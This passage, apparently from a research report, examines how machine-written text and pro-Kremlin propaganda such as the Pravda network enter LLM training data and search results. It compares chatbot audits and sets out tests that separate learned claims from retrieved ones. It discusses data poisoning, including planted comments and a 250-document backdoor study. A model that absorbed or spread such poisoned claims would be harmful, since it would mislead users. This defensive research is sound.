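A detector could remove machine-written pages directly, but the developer has to choose between missing more of them and losing more human text. In benchmark results that He and Govindan cite for the detector Binoculars, lowering the share of human texts wrongly flagged from 5% to 1% raised the share of machine-written texts missed from 20% to 27%. The first two rows of the table apply these rates to a million pages, a quarter of them machine-written. The third row assumes that most of the machine-written text comes from newer models and that the detector catches only a tenth of it.

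| Sensitivity | Specificity | Machine-written pages removed | Human pages lost | Machine-written share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 200,000 | 37,500 | 6.6% |
| 73% | 99% | 182,500 | 7,500 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 99% | 25,000 | 7,500 | 23.3% |

The stricter setting keeps 30,000 more human pages and 17,500 more machine-written ones, which many developers would consider a good trade. In the third row, the filter loses as many human pages as in the second but has almost no benefit. This is a realistic possibility because He and Govindan's method missed many sites built with models from 2026.

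Detectors like Binoculars flag predictable text, so the human pages lost to filtering come more often from people who write predictably, whether by habit or because they have to. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) compared human-written and machine-written texts in three collections and found the two hardest to tell apart in news reports, where the human texts were also the most predictable. Predictability is a plausible explanation for the difficulty, although the differences between collections were small compared with the variation within them. It would apply equally to legal notices or instructions.

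Writers who use more than one language may lose the largest share of their pages. At the setting Visokay and colleagues used, a filter based on their main detector would delete more than a quarter of human-written pages that combine English with another language, about six times the rate for English-only pages. This comparison groups pages by language, so it doesn't show whether the detector is also biased against people who write in English as a second language.

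Cost is another obstacle. At He and Govindan's prices, checking all the web documents that Olmo 3's developers had left after deduplication would cost about $2 million with Binoculars and over $600 million with Pangram's commercial detector. A company might negotiate a lower price, but Binoculars, the cheaper detector, is the one that failed on the newer models.

Judging whole sites instead of single pages reduces mistakes, but only 9% of the roughly 1.3 million sites that He and Govindan started with had enough English prose to be judged this way. A developer would need another method for the rest.

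Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would remove the wrong pages for some purposes. It would delete a plumber's correct advice because a chatbot drafted it, but keep a historian's own account of a flood that never happened. A detector is most useful when the concern is machine writing itself, for example when a developer wants to preserve the variety of human text.

### Dates and sources

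Developers can avoid nearly all chatbot-written text by using only pages captured before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Common Crawl records the capture date, so a site owner can't backdate a page as the uploaders on Zenodo did. But the model then learns nothing from the web about later events. Old snapshots also contain plenty of scraped, spun and machine-translated pages, and the capture date doesn't show whether a claim is true. As a compromise, developers could use older captures for subjects that change slowly, such as frozen pipes, and newer ones where recent information matters.

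The age of a site is a weaker safeguard than the date a page was captured. He and Govindan compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites. On 14.0% of the sites, their detector scored the later pages as distinctly more machine-written. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a change. A developer who trusts every site founded before 2022 would therefore admit many pages that probably came from a chatbot.

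Another option is to draw more heavily on sources that have less fabricated text. Visokay and colleagues found machine-written shares of 11.6% for the most central domains and 27.5% for the least central. In a corpus with equal numbers of pages from each group, the overall share would be 19.6%, and using each page from the central group three times would lower it to only 15.6%.

Weighting by source works better against particular publishers than against machine-written text in general. It also reduces the share of small sites, which may be the only source for a village's history or a rare trade. Reputable sources can contain fabrications too, as when a peer-reviewed journal repeated claims about bixonimania, an invented disease.

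Signs that a site's owner wants readers to return could help set the weights. Links for subscriptions or donations appeared on 8.6% of ordinary sites and 3.1% of mainly machine-written ones in a study by He and Govindan. Such a link is a reason to give a site somewhat more weight, but its absence means little because more than 90% of ordinary sites don't have one either.

### Comments, earlier crawls and labels

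Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page. Extraction software could remove them, or mark where they begin so that a developer can filter them by stricter standards. The researchers also suggest flagging pages where anyone can post without an account. They haven't tested either proposal. Removing all comments would discard some useful text, because people often correct an article in the comments, and forum answers can be worth keeping. DCLM's developers used popular Reddit answers as examples of good text.

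They also propose comparing snapshots of the same page and treating newly added comments as riskier. This check is looser than matching hashes because it allows a page to change, but it shows which part is new. It misses text planted before the first snapshot and also flags honest new comments. It works only if the developer keeps more than one version. Olmo 3's developers kept the latest of several near copies, which could be the version with the planted comment.

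Many of these signals are too weak to justify deleting a page but are still worth recording. A developer can keep each doubtful document and store with it the domain, capture date, detector score, number of copies and position of any comments. With these labels, the developer can use a suspicious group less often or leave it out of one training run for comparison. The developer can also add the domain to the training text, as in the experiments with source metadata. Keeping the documents also allows the developer to rescore them if a better detector appears.

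Labels don't protect a model by themselves. If the developer uses a document half as often, the model still learns its claims, but more slowly. Deletion is safer for text that someone has confirmed as deliberate poisoning, because a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. If the only evidence against a page is a high detector score, a lower weight is usually better, since the writer may well be a person with a plain style.

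## Testing whether a model learned a false claim or looked it up

A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have learned it in training or fetched it from a web page seconds earlier. The difference matters because the company that runs the chatbot can block a web page at once, but correcting a learned claim takes further training. Tests of chatbots often don't show which happened, as with the invented disease bixonimania.

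Researchers have debated this question most in the case of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish no original content. The sites copy material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translate it automatically and republish it in bulk. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024.

### Who the Pravda sites are for

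The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argued in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network's most likely audience is software. It found that the sites had no search function and that scrolling often failed. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, while the network was publishing an estimated 3.6 million articles a year. The organisation used the term "LLM grooming" for the suspected tactic of placing large amounts of text online to make language models more likely to reproduce a certain view.

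The report says only that the network "may" have this purpose, and it gives two other possible motives, which are to saturate the web so that more people come across the material, and to make claims seem true by repeating them in many places. The network is also suspected of targeting search engine crawlers, so a lack of human readers doesn't show that the operators are aiming at training data. The timing is weak evidence too. The American Sunlight Project dates the network to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but NewsGuard (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, dates it to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. NewsGuard may be counting more of the network's sites.

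The figure of 3.6 million articles a year is rough. The researchers counted the articles that ten sites published in 48 hours in early 2025 and scaled up to 97 sites and a full year. One site supplied half of the sample. The researchers considered the result an underestimate because it excluded some of the busiest sites. But many of the articles are copies of one another, so deduplicating a corpus would remove many of them.

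Later accounts were much less cautious. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", although it also discussed training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) then reported that the articles had entered the training data, but NewsGuard had not tested this.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

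NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread. It used three prompts for each story: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a "malign" prompt intended to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots a few weeks later in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and got a much lower figure. They asked each chatbot 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

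| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of claims | 15 stories from its own catalogue of false claims | 5 of NewsGuard's stories, 3 widely debunked claims, 5 obscure claims from Pravda articles |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign | Yes-or-no questions with a request for sources |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a warning to be cautious | Confirming it |
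| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ far less in the share of answers with links than in the share that repeated a claim. This suggests that the chatbots came across Pravda pages about as often in both, and that differences in question wording and grading account for much of the gap. For example, NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social, which he had not done, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. If chatbots repeated a story in 10% of answers to neutral questions, 35% to leading ones and 55% to malign ones, the average would also be 33%, but someone who asked a neutral question would be much less likely to get an answer that repeated the story.

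Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers against a model even when they flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules don't support this, because an answer that called the claim misinformation counted as a refutation. The rules did count an answer against the model if it repeated the claim with only a general warning.

The later audit may also have been easier for the chatbots because, by April 2025, a search could find refutations of some of these stories in NewsGuard's report and the coverage of it.

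Neither percentage measures how much the models had learned from Pravda pages. NewsGuard had no comparison group of false claims that the network had not spread. Of the 450 answers, about 151 repeated a false story and only 56 linked to a false Pravda article, so at least 95 of the repetitions came without such a link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. In a repetition without a link, the chatbot might have learned the claim, read it on another site, or accepted what the question assumed.

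At least some of the false stories were too recent for the chatbots to have learned them in training. One chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025 for a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump, and NewsGuard published its audit only about two weeks later.

### Claims that nobody else writes about

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable text about them. If only propaganda sites mention an incident, a search engine will return their pages first. The pattern of links fits this explanation well. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to a Pravda site, compared with 14 of 160 answers about NewsGuard's stories and 20 of 160 about the obscure claims.

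The 416 answers are weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be, because a chatbot usually gave much the same answer each time it was asked the same question. Four chatbots and 13 questions made 52 pairs, and all 34 answers with links came from five of those pairs.

Four of those five involved Microsoft's Copilot, which linked to Pravda sites in 28 of its 104 answers. ChatGPT-4o never linked to them, although the Copilot mode in the test reportedly ran on the same GPT-4o model. Microsoft may have modified its version, but a difference between the two products' search systems is a more likely explanation than anything the model had learned. Other chatbots also use different search systems, with Claude using Brave's search and Gemini using Google's index, according to FDD (2026), a research institute in Washington.

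Of the 34 answers with links, only four used the links to support a false claim. Ten others presented the Pravda articles as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one clearly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. So a reader could come to trust the sites somewhat even when the chatbot didn't confirm the claim.

However, a propagandist can exploit a data void deliberately by inventing an incident that no one else will have written about. Alyukov and colleagues consider this unlikely for the Pravda network, which copies popular and obscure stories alike, but they can't rule it out. They also left the chatbots' search settings at the default, so they didn't separate what the models had learned from what they looked up. A data void would also make a claim easier to learn in training.

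NewsGuard's broader monitoring also suggests that chatbots find some false claims through search. Mezha, a Ukrainian news site, reports that chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of NewsGuard's tests in 2024 and 35% in 2025. McKenzie Sadeghi, who works on foreign influence at NewsGuard, linked the rise to a change in chatbots, which had once declined to answer some questions and now relied on live search results.

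### Audits from 2026

Two newer audits deliberately chose claims that originate with Russian sources and found them in many answers.

The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have imposed sanctions on it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers either endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claims in some way. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, describes this as a problem with the live web, distinct from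 an attack on training data.

In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Both models repeated a false or contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers, including answers that named the source and warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of these repetitions and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers.

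These rates come from the hardest questions the testers could find, so they don't measure how often ordinary users meet propaganda. A single answer is also poor evidence. When the testers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence for it. The claim dated from July 2026, so the models had almost certainly looked it up.

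GDI also tested whether blocking sites keeps a model from repeating a retrieved claim, which is supposedly easier to stop than a learned one. In 34 pairs of answers from Claude, excluding a list of 191 sites cut the number of answers with those sites in the search results from 30 to 1. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to exclude a modest effect, but the result is plausible because other sites often carry the same story. This is especially true of stories on the Pravda network, whose sites take all their content from elsewhere.

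### Propaganda in Common Crawl and in a model

Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab have looked for direct evidence that models learn false claims in training. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), they counted pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

The low count for 2024 affects how to interpret NewsGuard's audit. If Common Crawl held only 37 of these pages in November 2024, models on the market the following March can hardly have learned much from them through Common Crawl. The models may still have learned the same stories from other sites. Developers also run their own crawlers, and DFRLab's count may miss pages at the network's older addresses.

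The 2025 count shows that newer models could learn from these pages, but not that they have. DFRLab writes that the material will "almost certainly" skew future answers on Russian foreign policy. The 40,000 pages equal about 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion items in a single monthly crawl, but they could make up a much larger share of the text on a particular claim.

To find out what a model had learned, DFRLab gave the opening of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without instruction tuning, and let it continue the text.

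| Source | In Common Crawl | Could the model continue the text? |
|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian state broadcaster RT on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Yes, nearly word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian campaign Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Ordinary pages of Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Empty pages, because the text loads only in a browser | No |
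| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, a type of text that Glassbridge sites also carry | Readable, unlike the ordinary pages | Yes, nearly word for word |

Word-for-word continuation is strong evidence that a text was in the training data. Even if a passage is so predictable that a model has a 90% chance of guessing each token, it has only a 0.5% chance of guessing 50 in a row. If the chance per token is 50%, the chance of guessing all 50 is less than one in a quadrillion. But the test doesn't show where Meta got the RT article, because other sites may have carried it too. It also doesn't show that the model treats the article as true or that a finished chatbot would repeat its claims.

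A model's failure to continue a text is much weaker evidence than success. Models mostly memorise passages that occur many times in their training data, and they can learn a claim without memorising any one page. DFRLab concludes from a model's failure to continue text from Reliable Russian News that being in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee being in the training data. This is correct, since developers discard most pages, but the test can't prove it because the model may have trained on those pages without memorising them.

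The test also provides little evidence about the Pravda network because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab chose this model because few large base models are publicly available. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" therefore rests on pages found in an archive and a few memorised texts from other sources.

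### Tests that separate learning from retrieval

Suppose a chatbot says the mill closed after a fire, when it actually closed because of a flood. An auditor can narrow down where the error came from with six tests, starting with the easiest to run.

| Test | Informative result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the date when the claim first appeared | It is later than the end of the model's training data | The model didn't learn the claim in training | Whether it retrieved the claim, guessed it or took it from the question |
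| Read the cited pages | One of them blames a fire | Retrieval supplied or confirmed the claim | Whether the model would have blamed a fire anyway |
| Switch search off and ask again | The model still blames a fire | It doesn't need a web page to make the claim | Whether it learned the claim or guessed |
| Compare models trained before and after publication | Only the newer one blames a fire | The newer model learned the claim | Whether another difference between the models explains it |
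| Give a base model the opening line of a suspect page | It continues the page word for word | The text was in its training data | Whether the finished chatbot asserts the claim |
| Search the training corpus, if it is public | The page is there | The model could have learned the claim from it | Whether this page caused the answer |

If a model gives a false cause for a fire only when search is on, it probably took the claim from a web page. But switching search off can also make the model decline to answer, which may hide a claim it has learned. Asking it which of two causes is more likely would reveal more.

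The auditor also has to confirm that web search is off. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations. Testing a model through its programming interface (API) gives the auditor more control, but the API may offer a different model from the public chatbot. OpenAI raised this objection to the Demos audit, which tested an OpenAI model that was never used in the public ChatGPT and has since been retired.

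Chatbots give some false answers because the question suggests them. To measure this, the auditor can invent similar claims, publish them nowhere and ask about them in the same way. Suppose a chatbot confirms 30 of 100 suspect claims with search on and 12 with search off, and also confirms 4 of 100 unpublished claims with search off. Search then adds 18 confirmations. About 4 of the other 12 probably occur because the model tends to agree, which leaves about 8 claims that it may have learned. It could have learned them from any site that carried them.

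The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a test in which the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models, without web search, 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives. The questions were in three languages and used neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Mistral's finished in the bottom third. Another Claude model graded the answers, which could have favoured the Claude models, although disinformation experts validated the grading. The scores can't show where a model learned a false claim, because many sites besides Pravda's spread the same narratives.

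The language of the question can also change the result. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a study of open-weight models adapted for Russian or Ukrainian, reports that the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. A test in English alone could miss a claim the model learned from Russian text.

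Comparing an older model with a newer one also requires unpublished claims, because the two models may differ in how often they agree with any claim they are asked about. In this invented example, search is off for both models.

| Claims | Confirmed by the older model | Confirmed by the newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published on the suspect sites between the two training dates | 6% | 16% | +10 points |
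| Invented for the test and never published | 5% | 12% | +7 points |

Only 3 of the 10 points are specific to the published claims, and with a few hundred questions, even those 3 could be due to chance. The cleanest comparison is between two models trained the same way, except that the suspect pages are left out of one model's training data, but usually only the developer can make it.

For a continuation test, the auditor should also try several ordinary articles about as old as the suspect page and some newer than the training data. If the model can't continue any of the older articles, its failure to continue the suspect page is little evidence that the page was missing from the training data. If it seems to continue the newer ones, they probably contain older text or stock phrases.

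A corpus search is possible only for models with public training data, such as the Olmo family. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches that data for passages that match a model's answer word for word. A match may be a common phrase that has nothing to do with the claim. If there is no match, the model may still have learned the claim from a rewording or a translation, so the auditor should also search for the names, places and figures in the claim.

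### Correcting a claim that the model has learned

DFRLab cites research in which 250 malicious documents taught models to output gibberish after a trigger, not to believe a false claim. That research doesn't support either of DFRLab's statements as worded: that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of highly capable models, and that full retraining is then the only remedy.

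In the same study, fine-tuning almost eliminated the German backdoor in one model, which contradicts the claim that only full retraining helps. The researchers knew exactly what to correct, but a developer who has identified a false claim about a mill knows this too.

Further training has taught models false claims, so it could presumably also correct one, though perhaps incompletely. The auditor should therefore test the model after this training by asking about the claim directly, setting tasks that depend on it, and repeating the questions in other languages.

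For the next model, keeping the pages out of the corpus is simpler. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded EU-sanctioned domains and the Pravda network from its training data and filtered Russian-language text by topic. A list of domains doesn't catch the same stories on other sites, or Wikipedia articles that rely on them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, nearly half of them in Russian. Text extraction may remove the link and keep the sentence it supports, so an auditor needs to look for these links in the original pages.
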